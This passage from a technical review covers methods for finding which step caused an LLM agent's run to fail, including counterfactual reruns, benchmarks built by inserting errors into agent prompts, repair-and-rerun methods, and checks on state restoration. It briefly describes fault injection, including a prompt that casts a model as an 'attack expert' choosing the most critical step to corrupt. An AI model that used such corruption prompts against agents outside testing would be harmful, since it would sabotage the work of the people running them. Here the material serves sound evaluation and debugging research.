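Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the chain, and it selected the tool call every time. The rule of choosing the step with the largest effect under common random numbers selected the retrieval instead in 52 of those runs. In the other eight, the two rules probably selected the same step because the tool call had reversed the retrieval, so the retrieval scored zero.

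He does not treat the disagreement as a mistake by either rule. The tool call was the last step where a new draw could still have changed the score, so it settled the outcome, but the retrieval made most of the difference. A developer who wants to add a last check before the damage happens may want to find the tool call, while one who wants to improve the agent's decisions will usually care more about the retrieval.

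The settling point also depends on how many continuations the developer uses, even when the agent and the recorded run stay the same. In nine runs out of ten, the tool call's effect is only 0.05. By a rough calculation, ten continuations per step would almost never distinguish this effect from zero, so the rule would pick the retrieval. A hundred per step would nearly always detect it, and the rule would pick the tool call.

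### Direct and mediated effects

A step can affect the outcome directly or by changing what the agent does next. To measure the direct effect, Mahale redraws a step and keeps every later action as it was. In the recorded run, redrawing the retrieval while holding the tool call at 1 gives an average score of 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. Subtracting this from the total effect under common random numbers leaves a mediated effect of −0.25.

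Forcing the later actions can create a situation that the agent would rarely produce. For example, if the retrieval changes to 0 while the tool call is held at 1, the two disagree, which happens only 10% of the time in the chain. Mahale recommends reporting how plausible the forced actions are in the cases where the redraw changed the step. An average over all cases would hide the problem, because it is 50% no matter how reliably the tool call copies the retrieval.

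The two effects can also work against each other. In a loan application, a retrieved document might support approval but also trigger an objection at a later check. Mahale gives a numerical case in which the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. Dividing the mediated effect by the total gives 133%, which makes no sense as a share. He had planned to rank steps by this share in a later experiment, and now excludes the steps where the two effects have opposite signs.

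### Steps at which the agent always does the same thing

Redrawing an action can't measure its effect if the policy always gives the same action. Suppose the tool call copies the retrieval every time instead of 90% of the time. Each redraw then repeats the recorded action, so the tool call's measured effect is zero even though it determines half of the score.

A zero of this kind means that the test never changed anything, so Mahale recommends reporting how often a redraw produced a different action. If none did, the developer has to force an alternative, as He and colleagues did with their coding agent.

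This matters for trained agents because training tends to make good choices more consistent. If an agent has learned to always check a customer's identity, a developer who redraws that step will see no effect, because the agent will make the same check each time. Forcing the agent to skip the check might still be disastrous.

### From a chain to a language model

Language models make the random draws harder to reuse. A model chooses each token by drawing a random number and taking the token whose share of the probability contains that number. Changing an earlier step alters the prompt, which alters those shares, so the same number may produce a different token.

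Mahale calculated how often two such draws agree when 18% of the probability has moved from some tokens to others. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens, using the same random number for both draws gave the same token 41% of the time in one set-up. With larger vocabularies and other distributions, agreement ranged from 0.4% to 63%. Maximal coupling, a better technique, compares both sets of probabilities before choosing and gives the same token 82% of the time whatever the vocabulary. It requires one extra pass through the model at each step.

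Even 82% agreement per token is low for a long message. At that rate, a 20-token message would match in full about 2% of the time, and after the first difference the two texts would tend to differ more and more. A developer who changed an early step in a real run could therefore seldom hold everything else fixed.

All these results come from artificial distributions and a chain that Mahale wrote. He planned an experiment on whether ordinary logs can be used to identify the steps with the largest effects in a working system, but had no suitable system to run it on. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools. The artificial tests are good evidence about which calculations can fail, since a method that fails on four steps is unlikely to be reliable on 50, but they don't show how often real agents behave like the chain.

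### AgenTracer's labels

Inserting errors into real runs gives up some control in exchange for realistic transcripts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used this approach to build training data from six multi-agent systems that worked on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks. For runs that had succeeded, their procedure is as follows:

1. Pick several steps at random.
2. Have a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn the action at one of these steps into a faulty one.
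3. Let the agents continue from there.
4. If the run now fails, label that step as the decisive error and stop. Otherwise, try the next step.

In one example, a function should return a list of items with a dictionary added at the end, but the fault makes it add the dictionary twice. For runs that had failed on their own, the same language model proposes a correction at each step in turn, and the first step whose correction leads to success gets the label. Together, the two procedures produced 2,476 labelled runs.

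Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to find the labelled steps. The table shows how often three models named the right step without being given the task's correct answer. Who&When, whose labels come from human readers, served as an outside test.

| Test runs | Qwen3-8B before training | Qwen3-8B after training | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer, coding | 1.2% | 18.9% | 11.0% |
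| AgenTracer, mathematics | 13.0% | 57.6% | 46.0% |
| AgenTracer, assistant tasks | 15.3% | 35.6% | 29.8% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | 5.6% | 37.3% | 38.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 3.5% | 20.7% | 19.0% |

The improvement on Who&When suggests that what a model learns from automatic labels carries over to failures that nobody inserted. Part of the improvement may come from counting steps more accurately rather than from finding causes, since Ma and colleagues showed that a model can lose many points by miscounting steps. The trained model did no better overall than Claude Sonnet 4 on those runs, and newer models have since scored higher than both. The AgenTracer scores combine the inserted errors with those found by correction, so they don't show which kind was easier to find.

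### Who&When Pro

*Who&When Pro*, which appeared in July 2026, is the largest collection of inserted errors. It contains 12,326 failed runs with text, images or video, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks. Labelling this many by hand, as was done for the original *Who&When*, would have been impractical.

The collection's developers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step. They insert an error there by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt for that step only, then let the agent continue. Jin and colleagues add that the collection keeps an insertion only if it turned success into failure, and that it covers 18 types of error in 15 agent frameworks.

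Replaying the prefix exactly has advantages over human labelling. Every step before the inserted error comes from a run that succeeded, so those steps were at least good enough for success. The method also gives a clear record of what changed and where, so no annotator has to choose between several plausible mistakes.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three general-purpose models on 311 of the runs, in which an agent called ALFAgent plays a text-based household game. GPT-4.1 found the inserted error in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Each run has 30 steps, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Deleting the agent's written reasoning and leaving only its other text lowered the scores by 42 to 46 percentage points.

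### Finding the error without following the run

High scores on inserted errors may have little to do with understanding the failure. In one of the household runs, the agent says a book is ready to be put in place, although it said in an earlier step that it had not found the book. Checking this requires comparing the two steps. Xu and Gao asked whether a program could find the error without comparing them.

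A simple classifier, trained on word counts, scores each step separately without access to the task and picks the step with the highest score. Given only the agent's reasoning, it found the inserted error in all 311 household runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another framework, smolagents. In the household runs, it gave the most weight to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". Prompting an agent to make a mistake evidently changes how it writes.

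The household runs contain an even simpler clue, because the agent writes down no reasoning after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs, without using the content of any step.

Xu and Gao tested whether models use this clue by adding plausible reasoning to the later steps and leaving the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so neither had relied much on where the reasoning stopped. Rewording the erroneous step barely changed their scores either. The general-purpose models seem to have relied at least partly on the content of the steps.

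After training on the benchmark's labels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model both found at least 99.7% of the errors. When the reasoning was added, the smaller model's score fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger model's by 31 to 36. Before training, the same change had lowered the larger model's score by only 4.5 points. The models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which does not help with an ordinary failure.

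These results concern two of the eight text-based frameworks in Who&When Pro, the only two whose runs include the agent's reasoning. They don't show that all the labels there are easy to guess. But a developer who trains a model on inserted errors should check that the model still works without such clues.

### Whether inserted errors resemble natural ones

Xu and Gao compared results on the 108 inserted errors and 55 natural failures in the AFTraj benchmark. In this benchmark, a model reads each run turn by turn and must raise an alarm at the turn where the failure begins.

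| Method | Inserted errors found | Natural failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier trained on a model's activations | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The trained classifiers do far better on inserted errors, while GPT-4.1 does slightly better on natural failures, so the ranking depends on the mix of the two. The activation classifier comes first on the benchmark as published, where 66% of the failures are inserted, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake it if that share fell below 63%.

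The type of task explains some of the gap, because every coding failure in the test is inserted and most failures in the general agent tasks are natural. Within the agent tasks, the word classifier's advantage on inserted errors shrinks from 46 points to 12.5, which could be due to chance with only 68 runs. In a larger set of 468 agent failures, however, the wording of a turn helped to locate inserted errors but not natural ones. A classifier that used the wording found 64% of the inserted errors, while one that used only a turn's format, length and position found 45%. For natural failures, the figures were 58% and 63%.

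Choosing where to insert an error can also make it unlike a natural one. AgenTracer's published algorithm picks steps at random, but its appendix includes a prompt for a model to act as an "attack expert" and find the most critical step to corrupt. Agents may naturally fail because of a small misreading at an ordinary step, or because of several minor problems that a single inserted error can't reproduce.

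*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark on how early an agent's failure can be caught, sets out checks for these problems. An inserted fault should match a documented type of agent failure, and runs with faults should otherwise resemble clean ones. A simple detector that looks only for traces of the insertion should be unable to pick out the faulty runs, and people should confirm that a sample of the faults are real mistakes. The ALFAgent runs clearly fail the detector test.

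Faults in an agent's environment may be easier to imitate. A tool that a tester has switched off looks to the agent much like one that broke on its own. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents 275 runs from five systems, with ten kinds of fault such as broken tools, long delays and corrupted tool output. Each faulty run has a matching run on the same input without the fault, for comparison. These tests show how well a method finds technical faults, but many agents fail because they make poor decisions.

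### Whether the inserted error caused the failure

A tester who inserts an error knows where it is, but not necessarily whether it caused the failure. Many inserted errors are harmless. In Mohammadi's customer-support runs, for example, the customer often got the right result anyway. Keeping only the runs that end in failure removes most of these cases, but some harmless errors will remain, because the agent also makes its later choices again and one of those may have caused the failure.

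The log-and-patch example shows how this produces a false label. If a tester takes a successful run and makes the agent skip the log, the agent picks its patch afresh and fails half the time. AgenTracer's procedure would label the skipped log as the decisive error after a single failed run.

Suppose the procedure tries the log and the patch in random order, inserting patch B at the patch step, and stops at the first failure. It labels the log in 30% of cases, labels the patch in 60% and finds no failure in the remaining 10%. A third of its labels would therefore be on the log, which made no difference. Shah found the same confusion when redrawing an early inert step, but here the errors become part of the answer key.

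If an agent sometimes fails a task without any inserted error, a single failure after an insertion is weak evidence that the error caused it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks, failed every time on 28, and had mixed results on the other 45. A single failure after an insertion would be much stronger evidence on the 77 reliable tasks than on the 45 with mixed results.

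A tester can use factual reruns to find the false labels. The agent would fail just as often when it opens the log, so the tester would reject that label. It would fail 80% of the time with patch B and 20% with patch A, which would confirm the label on patch B. These reruns multiply the cost of building a large dataset, but a tester could check a random sample of the labels to estimate how many are wrong.

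Even a confirmed cause might not be the only one, because a better check later in the run might also have prevented the failure. *DeFA* (2026), which tests a method for attributing failures, notes that some Who&When Pro runs have several acceptable answers. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives a diagnosis credit if acting on it changes the outcome, without asking for a unique cause. A diagnosis that points to the later check can therefore earn credit even though the trouble began earlier.

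## Repairing a step and running the agent again

When a run fails without a deliberately inserted error, a developer can still test a suspected step by correcting it, letting the agent continue from there and checking whether the run succeeds. Several methods automate this and recover a useful share of failed runs. But a successful repair is weaker evidence about what caused the failure than it seems.

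### Rewriting an instruction and resuming

Ma and colleagues, who found many doubtful labels in Who&When, built DoVer to test suspicions about which step went wrong. A language model splits a failed run into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, the model names a suspect step and writes a correction, either a new plan for the orchestrator or a clearer instruction from the orchestrator to another agent. DoVer doesn't change the other agents' tools or code.

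The software saves a checkpoint at every step, including the messages so far and the browsing agent's history. DoVer loads the checkpoint, replaces the suspect message and lets the agents generate new steps from there, leaving the earlier ones unchanged. It runs each correction three times.

Published logs don't contain enough information to restore a run, so Ma and colleagues ran the tasks again with GPT-4o and repaired the new failures. Most of the tests used Magentic-One, but the last row of the table comes from a system that solves mathematical word problems.

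| Tasks | Failed runs with a tested correction | Corrections tested | Success rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 23 | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 25 | 99 | 17.6% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 25 | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus | 141 | 198 | 49.0% |

Ma and colleagues also use the results to judge the original suspicion. They call it validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and refuted if the agents usually carried out the correction but got little closer to the goal. On the two sets of tasks from Who&When, they validated about 16% of the suspicions and refuted 14% to 21%. Most of the rest were inconclusive, often because the agents had not followed the new instruction.

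The inconclusive cases could still be useful. In one, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's corrections solved this task and two others.

Two methods that criticise and revise the answer at the end of the run recovered none of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. Going back to an earlier step therefore seems to work better than revising the final answer. But the main experiments don't test whether the agents would have succeeded just as often if they had gone back without a correction.

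### Replacing a step and predicting the rest

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) studies single agents and tests every step except the last, without picking a suspected step in advance. For each step, a language model proposes three slightly edited replacements. The earlier steps stay fixed, and in principle the agent performs all the later ones again. A step counts as causally responsible if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success.

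In practice, the experiments executed the changed run only for MBPP, a set of short Python problems with tests. For the other three benchmarks, a language model predicted how the changed run would end. (One line in the appendix lists GSM8K among the executed tasks, but the description of that experiment specifies prediction.)

| Tasks | Failed runs repaired | How the changed run was checked |
|---|---|---|
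| GSM8K, school mathematics | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | Prediction |
| MBPP, programming | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | Execution |
| SealQA Hard, web research | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | Prediction |
| MedBrowseComp, medical web research | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | Prediction |
| Total | 555 of 1,299 (42.7%) | |

Predictions therefore account for 354 of the 555 repairs, or 64%. The MBPP figures are also uncertain, because the listed passes and failures add up to 1,011, not the listed total of 947.

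Prediction is riskiest for web research, because a new search query returns new pages and the model must predict both what they contain and what the agent would do with them. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks by hand. Excluding nine unclear cases, they confirmed 20 of 22 on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp. Even when a predicted answer is correct, the agent might not have reached it.

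The model that wrote the replacements was given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful replacements fell from 62.6% to 41.4% in 21 SealQA Hard runs and from 64.7% to 58.7% in 61 MedBrowseComp runs. It did not fall on the other two benchmarks. Some of the web repairs probably worked because they added information the agent didn't have. Keeping the edits small does not prevent this, because changing a single name or number can give the answer away.

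A method can repair many failures without finding the faulty step. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 80.3% of its MBPP failures, almost twice CausalFlow's rate. CausalFlow did better on the other benchmarks, but Self-Refine's prompts did not include the correct answer.

Many of the GSM8K failures may also have needed no repair. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as labelled steps, and the model solved 75.0% of the problems in this format. It solved 88.1% when it could reason freely, the same rate that CausalFlow reached after its repairs. The model could evidently solve many of the problems it had failed, and a fresh attempt might have been enough.

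### Using the result to revise the diagnosis

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the repair to improve the diagnosis. A language model names a suspect step and writes a correction for that error. The agent then runs again with the correction. If the new run succeeds, the model compares the two runs to make its final choice of step.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes how the rerun works. The correction is a message added to the recorded conversation at the chosen point. The agent continues from there at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The conversation before the message stays fixed, but Lin and colleagues don't state how they restore other state, such as files or databases.

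REFLECT's main result is its accuracy in locating errors, not a recovery rate. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls. This supports the idea that repairs can help locate an error, to the extent that the benchmarks' labels are right.

### How often an irrelevant repair succeeds by chance

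Suppose a run has a 20% chance of success if the agent simply continues again from some step. A developer who suspects that step writes five corrections, none of which makes any difference. The probability that at least one of the five runs succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

The developer would then probably conclude that the step caused the failure. The rule for counting successes greatly affects this risk, as the table shows for a correction that does nothing.

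| Success rate of an unchanged rerun | At least 1 success in 3 | At least 1 success in 5 | At least 2 successes in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 1% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 10% |
| 40% | 78% | 92% | 35% |

CausalFlow uses the rule in the second column, and DoVer uses the stricter rule in the last one. But DoVer tests about four corrections per run on the GAIA questions from Who&When. If the unchanged success rate were 20%, at least one of four useless corrections would be validated 36% of the time. DoVer validated 16% of its corrections on these questions, but without knowing the unchanged success rate, nobody can tell how many of those validations were due to luck.

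In CausalFlow, Bonagiri and colleagues flag a step only if a replacement works, so 100% of flagged steps should have a working replacement. They report that only between 68% and 84% do, possibly because some replacements failed on a second try.

Unchanged reruns succeed at very different rates. In *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark set in a simulated retailer's back office, agents recovered from their failures in 27.7% of unchanged reruns started from randomly chosen steps. The same paper cites a rate of 6.9% for unguided reruns on another dataset.

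*Before the Fall* describes a check that a developer can make before blaming any step. It compares how often the agent fails from a given prefix with how often it fails from the beginning. In 13 of 25 natural failures by small local models, the agent had entered a situation that made failure more likely. In another five, the agent was already prone to fail at the start, which suggests a lack of ability rather than a mistaken step. The remaining seven were unstable. Looking for one decisive step therefore made sense in only about half of these runs.

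### When the repair works but the step was not the cause

A repair can really improve an agent's results and still lead a developer to blame the wrong step. In the log-and-patch example, suppose the agent opened the log, applied patch B and failed. A developer suspects the log and adds a message at that point telling the agent to use patch A. The agent obeys, and 80% of the new runs succeed, compared with 50% of unchanged reruns from the same point. Opening the log still had no effect. The success rate rose because the message named the right patch, and the message would have worked at any point before the agent chose a patch.

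Many repairs give the agent information it didn't have. Zhang and colleagues describe the corrections behind AgenTracer's labels as "oracle guidance", meaning help from a source that knows more than the agent did. Such a correction shows that someone with better information could have rescued the run at that step, but not that the agent made a mistake there.

A repair can also undo damage from an earlier step. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy fixes the run, and so does correcting the amount. Both repairs earn credit, but *ReplayRCA* states that an effective intervention is not the same as the root cause.

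Ma and colleagues likewise found that several different corrections could each make the same failed run succeed, so any one successful repair is weak evidence about where the failure began.

Correcting a real error can also fail to rescue a run, because a second error may be enough to ruin it. A rule like DoVer's could then refute a correct suspicion. In *ReplayRCA*, there were five failures out of 62 that none of 13 language models could repair with a single action, possibly because several independent mistakes had combined.

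These problems also affect training data. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training on pairs in which the original step is the wrong example and its replacement is the right one. But if a second run would have succeeded without the replacement, the step labelled wrong may have been a good one.

### Unchanged reruns, placebo edits and wrong steps

Three controls address different parts of the problem:

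- A factual rerun measures how often the agent recovers by luck.
- A placebo edit changes the conversation in a similar way but contains no useful correction. It measures the effect of interrupting the agent or adding text.
- An edit at the wrong step applies a correction somewhere other than the suspected step. If it works equally well there, the success doesn't identify the suspected step.

| Study | Factual rerun from the same step | Placebo edit | Edit at the wrong step |
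|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (DoVer) | Not in the main experiments | Not in the main experiments | Not in the main experiments |
| Bonagiri and colleagues (CausalFlow) | No | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues (REFLECT) | No, according to *ReplayRCA* | Yes | Yes |
| *ReplayRCA* | Yes, five runs | No | One model restricted to the last step |

In *ReplayRCA*, a language model reads a failed run and names one step and a replacement action for it. The agent then continues from that step five times after the replacement and five times after its original action. The paper calls the second set a "paired placebo", but these are factual reruns. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The 13 models' average scores over 62 failures ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 points. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

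The subtraction can change which model looks better. Replacements from Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 47.7% of runs, compared with 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable tended to choose steps from which the agent often recovered without a replacement. After subtracting the success rate of the factual reruns, Fable scored 36.1 points and Opus 42.9.

A factual rerun must start from the same step as the repair. The *ReplayRCA* agents recovered in 27.7% of reruns from random steps but only 3.5% of reruns from just before their first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. Part of this gap exists because the developers kept only failures that agents rarely recovered from when restarted just before that action. An early restart may also give an agent another chance to read a document it had overlooked.

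One of the 62 failures shows how much the choice of step can matter. An agent handling a late delivery had failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine of the models rewrote the email at step 43, and for each of them at least four of five runs then succeeded, compared with one of five when the agent repeated its original email. Two others went back to step 34 and looked up a particular order, which gave three successes compared with none. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five of its runs failed, whereas three of five succeeded when the agent repeated its original refund and then wrote the email again.

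With five runs on each side, such results are only suggestive for a single failure. If the replacement at step 34 had no effect and three of the ten runs succeeded, all three successes would still be in runs with the replacement about 8% of the time by chance. Averages over many failures are more reliable.

*ReplayRCA* also limits how much information a repair can carry. The diagnosing model is told that the run failed but not why. It can choose only one action, and the software deletes or shortens free text so that the model can't send the agent a plan. The replacement action may still contain something the agent failed to work out, such as the correct refund amount. Even so, replacing an action this way is much closer to changing a step than sending the agent instructions would be.

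GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose which step to repair and 28.1 when it had to repair the last step of every run. A developer who tried only the last step would still have repaired many failures, and might have blamed that step for all of them. Some of those repairs were at the right place, because in some runs the only mistake was a missing action at the end.

Placebo edits also need care, because a placebo can turn out to be identical to the real edit. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) studies models that revise a failed mathematical proof after reading an error message from proof-checking software. As a control, the model receives the message from a different problem in the same place in its prompt. One version of the control matches the correct message's error type and length. For one model, this matched message was identical to the correct one on 37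 of 137 problems.

The apparent source of a message can matter as much as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical false claims from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The model corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move. A repair message could therefore help simply because the agent gives more weight to its apparent source, so a good placebo should appear to come from the same source.

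Lin and colleagues used the right kinds of control for repairs made through messages. But they ran the controls at a temperature of 0.2, which allows some randomness, and the main repairs at 0. Comparing the two would mix the effect of the message with the effect of the temperature.

### Whether the restored situation is the original one

All these comparisons assume that a restart puts the agent back where it was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for agents, using a fixed program that already knew the correct solution instead of a language model. The environment's tools failed at random in 5% or 20% of calls, and the program tried again after each failure.

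They saved 24 intermediate states and restored copies of each. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, confirmed that each copy was identical to its saved state. The table shows how many of the 24 states led to a different sequence of events.

| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same random seed | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
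| A restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| The same, after also restoring the position of the random stream | 0 | 0 |

A program's random draws come from a long sequence of numbers, and the seed determines which sequence it uses. The live run had already used part of its sequence when it reached the saved state. The saved state did not record how much, so every restored copy started from the beginning. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as each other, but not the same ones as the live run. A developer who compared the copies only with each other would have found perfect agreement and missed the problem.

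Pakhomov and Nijkamp would have expected about 45% and 84% of states to differ if the restored copies had simply had new luck, and they observed 38% and 83%. New luck is acceptable for estimating a step's average effect, provided it varies between continuations, but not for finding out what would have happened in one particular run with the same luck, which is the purpose of common random numbers.

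Using the same random sequence across runs can also make an experiment look more precise than it is. If five continuations start at the same point in the sequence, they may all meet the same tool failure at the next call. They then provide less information about the environment than five independent runs would, even if the language model's choices vary.

The final grade was the same in every comparison because the program retried each tool until it worked. A check based only on grades would have found nothing wrong. A language model might give up or change its plan after a failed call, but this experiment doesn't show how often that would alter the result.

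A second environment, AppWorld, had a more serious fault. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, the running software kept using the version in its memory and gave no error message. A repair tested this way would start with the effects of the original run still present. For example, an agent correcting a refund might find that the customer had already received one. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp fixed the fault, all 25 restored copies in their test matched.

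### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. A researcher should:

1. Save a state from which the agent can actually continue, including random streams and other data in the running program.
2. Change only the part of the history that the explanation blames, and let the same agent continue.
3. Restore the state without any edit, compare it with a separately executed original and report how often the two agree.
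4. Match this check to the claim. A claim about one particular run needs exact agreement under the same random draws. A claim about an average needs repeated runs whose results agree within a margin fixed in advance.

They also ask researchers to confirm that the check can detect a difference when there is one. A method that needs fewer resources could replace the experiment for individual runs if its developers had validated it on a representative set of such experiments and reported its errors. Under this rule, a hindsight label could support a causal claim only after somebody had compared it with interventions.

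Changing the conversation history doesn't always measure the full effect of an error. Suppose an agent deleted a file, and a researcher removes the deletion from the history but leaves the file missing. The agent now faces a combination of history and files that could not have arisen naturally. A new run then measures only how reading about the deletion affected the agent. To measure the full effect, the researcher has to restore both the history and the files to a point before the deletion and run the agent from there.

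Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured agreement rate in DoVer, CausalFlow, REFLECT or the other methods they reviewed. They have not yet applied the complete standard to a language-model agent. *ReplayRCA* comes close to meeting the standard's requirement for restoration, because the software repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every observation matches the record exactly. This works well because the simulated environment contains no randomness.

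### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Exact replay may be impossible with commercial models that run on someone else's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model identical requests with the same random seed, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs from one provider are a small sample, but other researchers have also found differences between supposedly deterministic runs. Researchers can still estimate average effects with these models by running each version many times.

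Some actions can't be undone. Restoring a database does not recall an email or return money that a customer has already spent. Developers can test such actions only in a simulation, and how far they can trust the results depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real system.

In a live system, a supervisor has to decide whether to step in before it knows how the run will end. *ReplayRCA* tests this by showing a supervising model each irreversible action before it happens and letting it replace one action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol benefited from hindsight, as its repairs on the 62 failures raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it had read the finished run, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised live. For three other models, the two figures did not differ detectably.

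Cost depends mainly on whether anyone runs the agent again. CausalFlow's main experiments cost about $85 in model calls, or 15 cents per repair, but most of those repairs relied on predictions. Testing 13 models on 62 failures in *ReplayRCA*, with ten continuations each, could take about 8,000 partial runs. Its developers used small models as agents and estimate that frontier models would need 10 to 100 times as much computation per repair.

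Better agents also make suitable failures harder to find. *ReplayRCA* ran a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 times on 70 tasks and reran each failed task twice. Only three of the failures recurred often enough to qualify for the benchmark. In unchanged replays of these three, the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of the runs, so there was no stable failure left to repair.
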